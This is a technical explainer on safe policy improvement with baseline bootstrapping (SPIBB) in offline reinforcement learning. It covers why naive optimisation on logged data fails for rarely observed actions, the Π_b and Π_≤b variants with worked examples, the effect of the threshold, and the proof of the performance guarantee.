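# Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) and its variants

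## What problem does safe policy improvement solve, and why does ordinary learning from logged data fail?

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The algorithms take a fixed log of past decisions and the policy that made them, and compute a new policy intended to perform, with high probability, at least about as well as the old one. They follow the data for actions with many examples in the log and keep to the old policy for actions with few. Laroche, Trichelair and El Asri (2017) described the first versions in a preprint, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, and Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) presented a reworked version under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

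Safe policy improvement is needed wherever trying out a new policy is slow or dangerous. Microsoft Research's June 2019 blog post *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of dialogue systems on personal devices, which their makers cannot update often. In crop management or drug testing, a single trial can last years, so many trials run in parallel under one policy, and a bad policy remains in use across all of them.

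### A treatment policy that nobody can test live

Physicians treating sepsis, an infection accompanied by organ dysfunction, decide every four hours how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients and sorted each dose into five levels, which makes 25 possible treatments per decision. The researchers had the log of what physicians did and who survived, but they could not experiment on patients to see whether another policy would do better. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) later applied a version of SPIBB to the same problem.

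The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a) between −R_max and R_max, and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. The model assumes that the state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, which is a strong assumption in medicine. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the learned treatments agreed with those of the first run only 26% of the time.

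The return of one run through the process is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. In the sepsis study, γ was 0.95, and the reward at the end of a stay was 100 for survival and −100 for death. An average stay had 13 steps, so the return was about 0.95¹³ × 100 ≈ 51 for a patient who survived and about −51 for one who died. Since 21% of patients died, the physicians' policy had an average return of about 30.

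Two functions describe how good a policy is from a given point onward. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the process starts in s and follows π. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. They determine each other:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),  V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a).

The performance of a policy π in an MDP M, written ρ(π,M), is its value at the initial state.

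The analyst doesn't know the true environment M* but has a dataset D of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The count N(s,a) is the number of times action a appears in state s in D. The analyst uses D to build an estimated model M̂. In M̂, the probability of moving from s to s′ under a is the fraction of the N(s,a) recorded cases that went to s′, and the reward for taking a in s is the average reward over all N(s,a) cases. The baseline policy π_b is the one already in use, which normally also produced the data. In the sepsis example, π_b is the physicians' practice, which an analyst can only estimate from D.

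### Why optimising the estimated model fails

The obvious method, which the SPIBB literature calls Basic RL, is to find the policy that maximises ρ(π,M̂) and deploy it. But M̂ is accurate for some state-action pairs and nearly useless for others, and the optimisation treats them all the same.

Suppose there is one state with two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 half the time, so it is worth 0.5. Action B gives a reward of 1 only one time in ten, so it is worth 0.1. The baseline takes A 99.9% of the time and B otherwise, for a performance of 0.4996. In a log of 1,000 decisions, B appears about once. Suppose it appears exactly once. In nine out of ten such logs, that trial gives no reward, and Basic RL settles on A, a gain of 0.0004 over the baseline. In the tenth, the trial gives a reward of 1, so B's estimated reward is 1, against roughly 0.5 for A. Basic RL then chooses B every time,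 and performance falls to 0.1 even though the model predicts 1.

The estimate of B is unbiased, since it averages to the correct 0.1 over many logs. The error comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates, which favours whichever estimate happens to be too high. The problem grows with the number of rare actions. If the state had twenty actions like B, each seen once, at least one would look perfect in 88% of logs (1 − 0.9²⁰).

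More data makes the estimate for any given state-action pair more accurate. If B had appeared ten times, its average would match or beat A's in fewer than one log in 500. But when a baseline takes some actions very rarely, some pairs are much rarer than others, and a longer log also includes pairs that a shorter one missed. So even a large log can contain pairs seen only once or twice.

In a problem with many steps, an error in one state's estimated value spreads to the actions that lead there. If one lucky trial makes a state look worth 1, then with γ = 0.95 any action that leads there looks worth 0.95, and the optimised policy will steer toward that state from several steps away. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same problem in current offline methods in general, where value estimates for actions with little data rest on extrapolation and the error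 can propagate through learning.

Something similar happened in the sepsis study, where Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients nearly always receive aggressive treatment and often die anyway, so the common treatments have poor recorded outcomes, and the algorithm favored minimal treatment, for which there was hardly any data. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a similar diagnosis by Jeter and colleagues from 2019, that rarer actions in sepsis data may have high but noisy estimated values. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, the estimated model also greatly overestimated the value of the policies learned from it. They discuss model estimates as high as 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that no patient died.

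A simulation allows a cleaner test because the true performance is known. Laroche and colleagues used a gridworld, a toy navigation problem, with 25 states and four actions. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 75%, in the opposite direction with probability 5%, and to each side with probability 10%. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the far corner. The baseline policy had a performance of 0.4, and the best possible policy had 0.6. For each dataset size, they ran 100,000 trials, each time generating a new log, training a policy on it and measuring that policy's true performance.

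They report both the mean performance over all such runs and the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the average over the worst 1%, here the worst 1,000. In the example with actions A and B, Basic RL has a mean of 0.46 (nine runs in ten at 0.5, one at 0.1) and a 1%-CVaR of 0.1, since it wrongly chose B in all of the worst 1% of runs. The 1%-CVaR is a fairly demanding measure, because if it is at or above the baseline, at most 1% of runs fell below the baseline. It covers only the risk from unlucky datasets, though. Each run is scored by the expected return of the policy it produced, and a policy with a good average can still do badly for individual patients.

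In the gridworld, Basic RL beat the baseline on average. But its mean performance did not rise steadily with more data and stayed well short of the optimum, because a fair number of runs produced catastrophic policies. Its 1%-CVaR was poor, sometimes even with very large datasets. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to state-action pairs seen only once or twice, and a second experiment supports their explanation. When they collected the data with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, so that no action was rare by design, the erratic behaviour disappeared and Basic RL was safe with 100 or more trajectories.

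Ordinary learning does not always fail. On randomly generated MDPs with a poor and highly random baseline, it was also among the best methods, both on average and in the worst runs. A poor baseline is easy to beat, and a highly random one produces data on a wide range of actions. Ordinary learning is most dangerous when the baseline is good and rarely varies its actions, which is presumably the case in most hospitals and companies.

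### What counts as a safe improvement

Safe policy improvement makes the demand on the new policy explicit. The algorithm must return a policy π such that

P(ρ(π,M*) ≥ ρ(π_b,M*) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the largest loss relative to the baseline that the user will tolerate, and δ is the probability of a larger loss that the user will accept. With δ = 0.05, the new policy must perform at most ζ worse than the baseline with probability at least 95%.

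In this definition, "safe" refers only to expected return, measured against the baseline's. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this doesn't guarantee safety in the everyday sense, such as staying out of dangerous states, unless the baseline was already safe. The objection is fair, and a user who needs such limits needs another way to impose them.

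One way to meet the demand is to collect enough data to make M̂ accurate everywhere, in which case Basic RL is good enough. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) bounds how far the policy that is optimal in the estimated model can fall short of the true optimum. The bound is proportional to the largest estimation error over all state-action pairs, so one poorly sampled pair can make it loose. Galesloot and colleagues call the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee prohibitively large.

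The alternative is to take the uncertainty into account while choosing the policy. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, started from the observation that a strategy computed from estimated parameters often performs quite differently from what its designer expected. Laroche and colleagues adapted their percentile criterion to the comparison with a baseline:

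maximise E[ρ(π,M)] over π, subject to P(ρ(π,M) ≥ ρ(π_b,M) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the expectation and the probability now run over models M, weighted by how credible each one is given the dataset (the Bayesian posterior). This is close to what one would want, a policy that is good on average over the possible worlds and rarely worse than the baseline in any of them. It is also hard to compute with, since it involves a distribution over entire MDPs.

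A common simplification replaces the distribution with a set. A model counts as plausible if it lies close enough to M̂ at every state-action pair:

Ξ = {M : ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ e(s,a) and |R(s,a) − R̂(s,a)| ≤ e(s,a)·R_max for all s, a}.

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, and e(s,a) is the error function, which shrinks as the count grows. For the transition probabilities alone, Petrik and colleagues use

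e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · ln(|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With this choice the true transition probabilities satisfy all the bounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For a problem the size of the gridworld, with δ = 0.05, the formula gives an error above 2 for any pair seen 12 times or fewer. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so for those pairs the plausible set excludes no transition probabilities at all.

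Whatever holds in every plausible model holds in the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. Petrik and colleagues therefore looked for the policy with the largest gain over the baseline in the worst plausible model:

maximise over π the minimum over M in Ξ of ρ(π,M) − ρ(π_b,M).

The two policies must be compared under the same M. In one example, the baseline makes a mistake in a state whose transitions are known exactly, then reaches a second state where the outcome is very uncertain. A better policy corrects the mistake and behaves identically in the second state. It earns 11 to the baseline's 10 in one plausible model, and −9 to the baseline's −10 in the other. The new policy is better by 1 in both models, but a test that compares its worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (10) would reject it.

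This problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Petrik and colleagues proved this by a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Finding the worst model for a single policy is manageable, because it amounts to solving an ordinary MDP in which an adversary picks the transitions. For a difference between two policies, the adversary has to find one set of transitions that is bad for the first and good for the second, and these aims can conflict in any state that both policies visit. The problem is NP-hard even when π is fixed and only the worst model remains to be found. It is tractable in special cases, such as when the transitions under the baseline are known exactly.

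### SPIBB's substitute

SPIBB gives up on maximising the worst-case gain. It keeps the plausible set for the constraint and uses the estimated model for the objective:

maximise ρ(π,M̂) over π, subject to ρ(π,M) ≥ ρ(π_b,M) − ζ for every M in Ξ.

SPIBB looks for the policy that performs best in the most likely model, among those that are approximately safe in every plausible model. A solution always exists because the baseline satisfies this safety constraint. However, the chosen policy may not be the one with the largest guaranteed gain.

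Checking the constraint for an arbitrary policy requires finding the worst model for that policy, which Petrik and colleagues showed to be NP-hard. SPIBB avoids this check by searching only among policies that copy the baseline on rarely observed state-action pairs. A proof gives a value of ζ for these policies in advance. The method approximately solves the problem above and takes about as much computing time as Basic RL.

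Laroche and colleagues took the idea from the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). A learner in this framework must either give a prediction that is accurate to within a set margin or answer "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for the cheapest of three routes. It has travelled only the middle one, at a cost of 13. A regression fitted to that experience puts the top route at 14, so the agent never tries it, although its true cost is 12. An agent that kept track of which costs the data determine would recognise that the top route's cost was still unknown and would try that route.

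A learner with only a fixed log cannot try what it doesn't know. Li and colleagues wanted to steer exploration, so they treated an unknown as a reason to try something. SPIBB makes the same distinction between known and unknown, but its rule, as Microsoft Research puts it, is "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it", so it leaves the decision to the baseline in unknown cases.

In SPIBB, "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline policy where there is too little data. In statistics, the term means resampling a dataset to see how much an estimate varies, and in reinforcement learning it usually means updating one value estimate from another.

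## How does SPIBB turn a baseline policy and a dataset into a new policy?

The original algorithm, Π_b-SPIBB, takes a dataset D, the baseline policy π_b and a threshold N∧. It requires the baseline's probability for every action in every state, not just its overall performance. It is named after Π_b, the set of policies that give every rarely observed action exactly its baseline probability. The algorithm finds the policy in Π_b that performs best in the estimated model M̂.

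Laroche and colleagues proposed a value-based and a policy-based algorithm in a 2017 preprint. In their 2019 paper, they developed the policy-based approach in two variants, Π_b-SPIBB and the looser Π_≤b-SPIBB.

### Counting, marking and modelling

The algorithm goes through the log once and counts how often each action occurs in each state. The pairs with counts below the threshold form the rare set, which the papers call the bootstrapped set:

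B = {(s,a) : N(s,a) < N∧}.

SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset, so one state can have both rare and well-observed actions. If a state never appears in the dataset, all its actions are rare, and the new policy copies the baseline there.

The same pass through the log supplies the averages for M̂. Rare pairs stay in the model, so their estimates still enter the calculation of values, even though they may be poor.

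A pair with no data has no average, so each implementation needs a convention. Galesloot and colleagues set all its transition probabilities to zero, which in effect ends the process after that action. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) disables the action in the model. The convention is critical for Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues tried starting unseen pairs at the highest possible value, but the results were awful because the optimised policy favoured untried actions. They used the lowest possible value instead. Π_b-SPIBB is less vulnerable to this problem because no policy in Π_b can make an unseen action more likely than it was under the baseline.

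### The two alternating steps

The search uses policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It starts from π_b.

The evaluation step computes the action values Q of the current policy π in M̂. It solves the earlier equations for Q and V, using the model's estimates in place of the true rewards and transition probabilities. Substituting the equation for V into the one for Q gives one linear equation per state-action pair, or 100 equations in 100 unknowns for the gridworld with 25 states and four actions. *spibb.py*, the published code for the algorithms, solves them exactly by inverting a matrix.

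The improvement step then builds a new policy π′, state by state:

- If a is rare in s, π′(a|s) = π_b(a|s).
- If a is the well-observed action with the highest Q(s,a), π′(a|s) is the sum of the baseline probabilities of all well-observed actions in s.
- For every other well-observed action, π′(a|s) = 0.

Ties can go either way. The two steps repeat until the policy stops changing.

In each state, the resulting policy acts as if it first draws an action from the baseline. It takes that action if it is rare in the dataset, and otherwise takes the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

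### A state with four actions

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the improvement step with a single state where actions 1 and 4 are rare and actions 2 and 3 are well observed.

| Action | Estimated value Q | Baseline | Rare? | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

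Π_b-SPIBB keeps action 1 at its baseline probability of 0.1 and action 4 at 0.2, whatever their estimated values. The baseline probabilities of the well-observed actions, 2 and 3, are 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 0.7. Action 3 has the higher estimated value, so Π_b-SPIBB gives it all 0.7 and gives action 2 a probability of 0.

Basic RL would put all the probability on action 4, which has the highest estimated Q-value. The state's estimated value would then be 4, compared with 0.1×1 + 0.4×2 + 0.3×3 + 0.2×4 = 2.6 under the baseline and 3.0 under the Π_b-SPIBB policy.

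The gain of 0.4 comes entirely from moving a probability of 0.4 from action 2 to action 3, whose estimate is higher by 1. The estimates for the rare actions don't affect it. If action 4 were really worth 0 instead of 4, the baseline and the new policy would both be worth 0.8 less than estimated, and the new policy would still be better by 0.4. The improvement guarantee for Π_b-SPIBB depends on keeping the baseline's probabilities for rare actions.

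One improvement step is usually not enough, because a change in one state alters the values of actions elsewhere. Suppose an earlier state has two well-observed actions. The first leads to the four-action state without any immediate reward, and the second has an estimated value of 2.7. With γ = 0.95, the first evaluation gives the first action a value of 0.95 × 2.6 = 2.47, so the improvement step chooses the second. But the same step raises the value of the four-action state from 2.6 to 3.0. If the Q-values in that state don't change, the next evaluation gives the first action a value of 0.95 × 3.0 = 2.85, and the policy in the earlier state switches to it.

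Basic RL would assign the same action a value of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, based only on action 4's uncertain estimate. Π_b-SPIBB also passes that estimate back to earlier states, but weights it by only 0.2, the baseline's probability of taking action 4.

### How Π_≤b-SPIBB drops bad-looking actions

Π_b-SPIBB has to keep taking action 1 a tenth of the time, even though it has the lowest estimate of all. Π_≤b-SPIBB relaxes the rule. A rare action may have any probability up to its baseline probability:

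Π_≤b = {π : π(a|s) ≤ π_b(a|s) for every rare pair (s,a)}.

The improvement step for this variant sorts the actions from highest to lowest estimated value and assigns probability in that order. A rare action gets its baseline probability, or whatever is left if that is less. The first well-observed action in the list gets all the remaining probability, and the procedure stops.

In the four-action state, the order is 4, 3, 2, 1. Action 4 is rare, so it gets 0.2. Action 3 is well observed, so it gets the remaining 0.8, and actions 2 and 1 get nothing. The state's estimated value is now 0.8×3 + 0.2×4 = 3.2. No other policy in Π_≤b has a higher estimated value, because the procedure always gives as much probability as it can to the best remaining action.

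Neither variant can raise a rare action above its baseline probability, so action 4 cannot exceed 0.2 even if it is the best choice. Only Π_≤b-SPIBB can lower a rare action's probability, and it does so when some well-observed action has a higher estimated value.

Lowering the probability of a rare action also relies on an uncertain estimate of its value. Suppose action 1 is really worth 8, and the few recorded cases were unlucky. Moving its probability of 0.1 to action 3 then lowers the expected value by 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5, more than the 0.4 gained by replacing action 2. For this reason, Π_≤b-SPIBB has no improvement guarantee, and *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) classes it as a heuristic.

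In the gridworld experiments of Laroche and colleagues, Π_≤b-SPIBB did better than Π_b-SPIBB when the baseline itself collected the data. They point out that a baseline tends to choose actions that are better than average, so an action it seldom takes is more likely to be a poor one. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy, a low count was no longer a sign of a poor action, and Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better.

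Laroche and colleagues mention another possible exception, which is learning in several rounds, with each new policy collecting the data for the next. Suppose an action succeeds nine times in ten but fails in its only recorded trial. Π_≤b-SPIBB may stop taking it, and later logs will then contain no trials that could correct the mistake. Π_b-SPIBB keeps taking the action at the baseline's rate, so its count keeps growing and can eventually pass the threshold.

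### When only one action is well observed

Π_b-SPIBB can change the policy only in states with at least two well-observed actions. If there is just one, that action receives the total baseline probability of all well-observed actions, which is its own baseline probability.

The earlier example is a case of this. Its log of 1,000 decisions contains action A 999 times and action B once. B is rare under any threshold above 1, so Π_b-SPIBB returns the baseline, which has a performance of 0.4996. This avoids the collapse that occurs with Basic RL in one log out of ten, but misses the small gain available in the other nine.

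Π_≤b-SPIBB does better here. In nine logs out of ten, the single trial of B gave no reward, so the algorithm drops B and performance rises to 0.5. In the tenth, B looks better than A, so the algorithm gives B the most probability it is allowed, the baseline's 0.1%, and performance stays at 0.4996.

If a baseline always takes the same action in a given state, its own log contains only that action for that state, and every other action has a baseline probability of zero. Neither variant can then change the policy there, however long the log is, because both depend on the baseline having varied its actions.

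### What the threshold does

N∧ sets how far the new policy can move from the baseline. *SPIBB-DQN* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) notes that the method becomes ordinary learning from the log when N∧ = 0, because no pair is rare, and reproduces the baseline as N∧ goes to infinity, because every pair becomes rare.

To see what happens in between, suppose the log contains 50 visits to the four-action state, with each action taken exactly as often as the baseline's probabilities suggest. The counts are then 5, 20, 15 and 10. If the estimated values stay at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the improvement step gives these probabilities for actions 1 to 4:

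| N∧ | Rare actions | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | none | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 11 to 15 | 1 and 4 | 0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| 16 to 20 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 21 or more | all | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |

A threshold between 11 and 15 gives the result in the paper's example. With a threshold between 16 and 20, action 2 is the only well-observed action, so Π_b-SPIBB leaves the baseline policy unchanged, but Π_≤b-SPIBB still moves the 0.1 probability from action 1 to action 2.

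The value that Π_b-SPIBB appears to achieve falls from 4 to 3.7, 3.0 and finally 2.6 as the threshold rises. The 4 in the top row depends on an estimate from ten observations, so it doesn't show that a low threshold is better.

A longer log has much the same effect as a lower threshold. With 100 visits in the same proportions, the counts double to 10, 40, 30 and 20, so a threshold of 12 leaves only action 1 rare. Once every state-action pair has reached the threshold, both variants solve the same problem as Basic RL, and the model should be more reliable by then.

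In the gridworld, Laroche and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 to 100 and found that larger values made both variants more conservative. The worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except that Π_b-SPIBB fell slightly below it at low thresholds on logs of only ten trajectories. With N∧ = 20, both variants were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets. These thresholds came from experiment, and Engelen and colleagues note that users commonly choose N∧ by hand and then compute the loss ζ that the theory allows for it.

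Sources differ on whether a state-action pair whose count is exactly N∧ is rare. Laroche and colleagues treat only pairs below the threshold as rare, while Galesloot and colleagues and the code in *spibb.py* also include pairs that equal it. The difference hardly matters except at N∧ = 0, where the second rule still treats unseen pairs as rare, so the method doesn't quite reduce to Basic RL.

### Convergence and computing time

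Laroche and colleagues prove that Π_b-SPIBB converges to a policy that is optimal in M̂ among all policies in Π_b. The usual convergence theorem for policy iteration doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that the policy can choose any action.

Their proof turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by using a semi-Markov decision process, a version of an MDP in which one choice can last for several steps. Each choice consists of taking a well-observed action and then following the baseline for as long as it draws rare actions. When the baseline next draws a well-observed action, the policy gets another free choice. In the four-action state, the policy gets a free choice with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 it keeps following the baseline and takes action 1 or action 4.

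Every policy in Π_b corresponds to a policy in this new problem, and vice versa. The constraint is now part of the environment, so the remaining choices are unrestricted. Policy iteration converges to the optimum in semi-Markov problems, so Π_b-SPIBB does too. Since the baseline belongs to Π_b, the resulting policy is never worse than the baseline in M̂, but this does not by itself establish how it performs in the true environment.

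Laroche and colleagues state that the convergence result also holds for Π_≤b-SPIBB. Because Π_≤b contains Π_b, the best policy in Π_≤b has at least as high a value in M̂ as the one that Π_b-SPIBB finds.

Most of the computing time goes into evaluation. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives this time as on the order of |S|³|A|³ per round. The gridworld has 100 state-action pairs and the sepsis study has 2,500 (100 states and 25 treatments), so evaluation in the sepsis study would take about 25³, or 15,625, times as much work per round.

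Basic RL has to do the same evaluation as Π_b-SPIBB. In *spibb.py*, both methods use the same loop and differ only in the improvement step, where Basic RL puts all the probability on the action with the highest value. The constrained improvement step of Π_b-SPIBB takes time proportional to the number of actions in each state, so Laroche and colleagues call the computation this adds to standard policy iteration insignificant.

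When Nadjahi and colleagues timed several algorithms on the gridworld, Π_b-SPIBB took more than twice as long as Basic RL to converge, at least in that implementation. It was slower than a later variant, Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which took twice as long as Basic RL. Π_b-SPIBB's running time still grows with the size of the problem in the same way as Basic RL's, whereas finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard.

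### The same policy without a model

Π_b-SPIBB can also work without building M̂. The model-free version keeps a table of Q-values and adjusts them directly from the recorded transitions. For a transition that starts in state s_j with action a_j, gives reward r_j and ends in s′_j, it moves Q(s_j,a_j) toward the target

y_j = r_j + γ Σ_{a′ rare} π_b(a′|s′_j) Q(s′_j,a′) + γ (Σ_{a′ well observed} π_b(a′|s′_j)) · max_{a′ well observed} Q(s′_j,a′).

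The target is the sum of the reward and two discounted values from the next state. The first is the value of the rare actions, each weighted by its baseline probability. The second is the value of the best well-observed action, weighted by the total baseline probability of all well-observed actions.

For a transition that gives no reward and ends in the four-action state, the rare actions contribute 0.1×1 + 0.2×4 = 0.9, and the best well-observed action contributes 0.7×3 = 2.1. With γ = 0.95, the target is 0.95 × 3.0 = 2.85, the same value as in the second evaluation earlier. Q-learning, the standard model-free method, takes the maximum over all actions, so its target would be 0.95 × 4 = 3.8.

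Laroche and Tachet des Combes write the target more compactly, as the reward plus the discounted maximum of Σ_a′ π(a′|s′_j) Q(s′_j,a′) over all policies π in Π_b. If no state-action pair is rare, Π_b contains every policy and the target becomes the ordinary Q-learning target.

Laroche and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP these updates have exactly one fixed point, a set of Q-values in which each value equals the average of its targets. They also prove that these are the Q-values of the policy found by the model-based algorithm.

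The updates have only one fixed point because of discounting. If the entries of two Q-value tables differ by at most d, the targets computed from them differ by at most γd, because the weights on the next state's actions add up to 1. With γ = 0.95, each full round of updates shrinks the largest difference between the tables by at least 5%, and less than 1% of it remains after 100 rounds. There can't be two different fixed points, because updates would leave both unchanged and the difference between them would not shrink.

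The fixed point matches the model-based solution because averaging over the logged transitions reproduces the model's probabilities. Suppose a state-action pair occurs four times in the log, and three of those transitions led to one state and the fourth to another. Averaging the four targets gives the two next states weights of 3/4 and 1/4, which are their transition probabilities in M̂. The average of the four rewards is the model's estimated reward. Setting the pair's value equal to the averaged target therefore gives the evaluation equation in M̂ for the constrained policy. If a pair never occurs in the log, there are no targets to average, so the equation leaves its value undefined.

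The model-free version still needs the counts to decide which actions are rare, but it doesn't need a table of transition probabilities. A neural network can therefore replace the table of Q-values, as in SPIBB-DQN, the version for problems with too many states to list.

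## What does SPIBB guarantee, and how is the guarantee proved?

Laroche and colleagues give a proof that the policy π returned by Π_b-SPIBB satisfies ρ(π,M*) ≥ ρ(π_b,M*) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ρ(π,M̂) − ρ(π_b,M̂)].

This is the form in the appendix to the 2019 paper. The main text has the logarithm outside the square root, but the derivation requires it inside, and *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) also puts it there.

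V_max is a known upper limit on the size of the return. It is at most R_max/(1−γ), the return from collecting the largest reward at every step forever, and is often much lower. In the gridworld, the agent collects a single reward of 1 at the end, so V_max is 1 whatever the discount factor.

The square root, written e∧ below, is the estimation error for a state-action pair seen exactly N∧ times. Quadrupling the threshold N∧ halves e∧. The confidence level matters much less, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. For a problem the size of the gridworld, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises e∧ by about 7%.

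The bracket is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. This gain is never negative, because the baseline belongs to Π_b. It lowers ζ because the proof shows that the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus the error term. If the error term is 0.3 and the estimated gain is 0.1, ζ is 0.2, so the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most 0.2. If the estimated gain is 0.4 instead, ζ is −0.1, so the new policy is better by at least 0.1.

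The error term is meant to cover all policies in Π_b at once, so the estimated gain can count as evidence even though the algorithm chose the policy by maximising that estimate.

The user learns the estimated gain only after running the algorithm, so Wienhöft and colleagues omit it when they calculate in advance the threshold a given ζ requires. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes the threshold as controlling a trade-off. A higher N∧ shrinks the error term but leaves less room for a gain in M̂. In the limit, the new policy is the baseline, so the error term and the gain are both zero.

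### What changed from the earlier result

Petrik and colleagues earlier bounded how far Basic RL can fall short of the true optimum. Their bound is 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times the largest error e(s,a), so it is infinite if even one state-action pair is missing from the dataset. Simão and colleagues note that at least one pair is almost always missing, even on very small tasks.

In the SPIBB theorem, N∧ replaces the smallest count, so pairs with fewer than N∧ observations don't enter the formula. In return, the theorem compares the new policy with the baseline, not the optimum. In their 2017 preprint, Laroche and colleagues add that the new policy comes within 4e∧V_max/(1−γ) of the best policy in Π_b. If the best policy overall depends on a rare action, this result doesn't guarantee that the new policy will come close to it.

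The constant is also larger, 4 instead of 2, so for the same tolerance, and ignoring the estimated gain, SPIBB needs about four times as many observations per pair, but only for pairs where it changes the policy.

### From observed frequencies to values

The proof starts with how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities. Take one state-action pair with N observations. The distance ‖P − P̂‖₁ is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. For one fixed set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by e/2 or more to exp(−Ne²/2). There are 2^|S| sets of states, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most

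2^|S| · exp(−Ne²/2).

This is essentially an inequality by Weissman and colleagues from 2003, which Petrik and colleagues use for their own bound. Setting the expression equal to δ/(2|S||A|) and solving for e gives

e = √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ),

which is e∧ when N = N∧. The division by |S||A| allows for an error at any of the pairs, and the extra 2 allows for errors in the rewards as well as in the transitions. All the failure probabilities together then add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair with N∧ or more observations has a transition error of at most e∧ and a reward error of at most e∧R_max.

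The next step turns these errors into errors in value. Suppose two models agree this closely at every pair, and let D be the largest difference between the Q-values of one policy in the two models. The difference has three sources:

- The immediate rewards differ by at most e∧R_max.
- The transition probabilities differ by at most e∧ in total, and no next state is worth more than V_max in size, so this adds at most e∧V_max.
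- The values of the next states differ by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD.

So D ≤ e∧R_max + e∧V_max + γD. Solving for D, and taking R_max to be no larger than V_max, gives

D ≤ 2e∧V_max/(1−γ).

Laroche and colleagues derive the same bound with matrix algebra. They suspect that the factor of 2 is unnecessary but have not proved it.

This would be enough if every state-action pair were well observed, but a policy in Π_b also takes rarely observed actions, for which the error can be far larger than e∧.

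### Treating rare actions as part of the environment

To handle rare actions, the proof uses the same semi-Markov decision process as the convergence proof. Each choice in this process is called an option, which consists of a well-observed action and any rare actions that the baseline draws immediately after it.

With options, it is enough to know where the whole option ends and how much reward it collects on the way, and no longer necessary to know where each rare action leads.

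A log collected by the baseline contains this information. If w is a well-observed action and r is a rare one, the run wrrwwrw splits into wrr, w, wr and w. Each piece starts with a well-observed action and continues as the option would, so it is one trial of that option. A pair with a count of N∧ therefore provides N∧ trials of its option, even if some of those trials pass through pairs that appear only once in the log.

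Because options last different numbers of steps, the proof multiplies the probability that an option ends after k steps by γ^k. Every option lasts at least one step, so these products add up to at most γ, and the argument about D still applies. The reward collected during an option can be as large as V_max, which is one reason for the factor of 2.

If the semi-Markov version of M̂ is accurate to within e∧, every policy π in Π_b satisfies

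|ρ(π,M*) − ρ(π,M̂)| ≤ 2e∧V_max/(1−γ).

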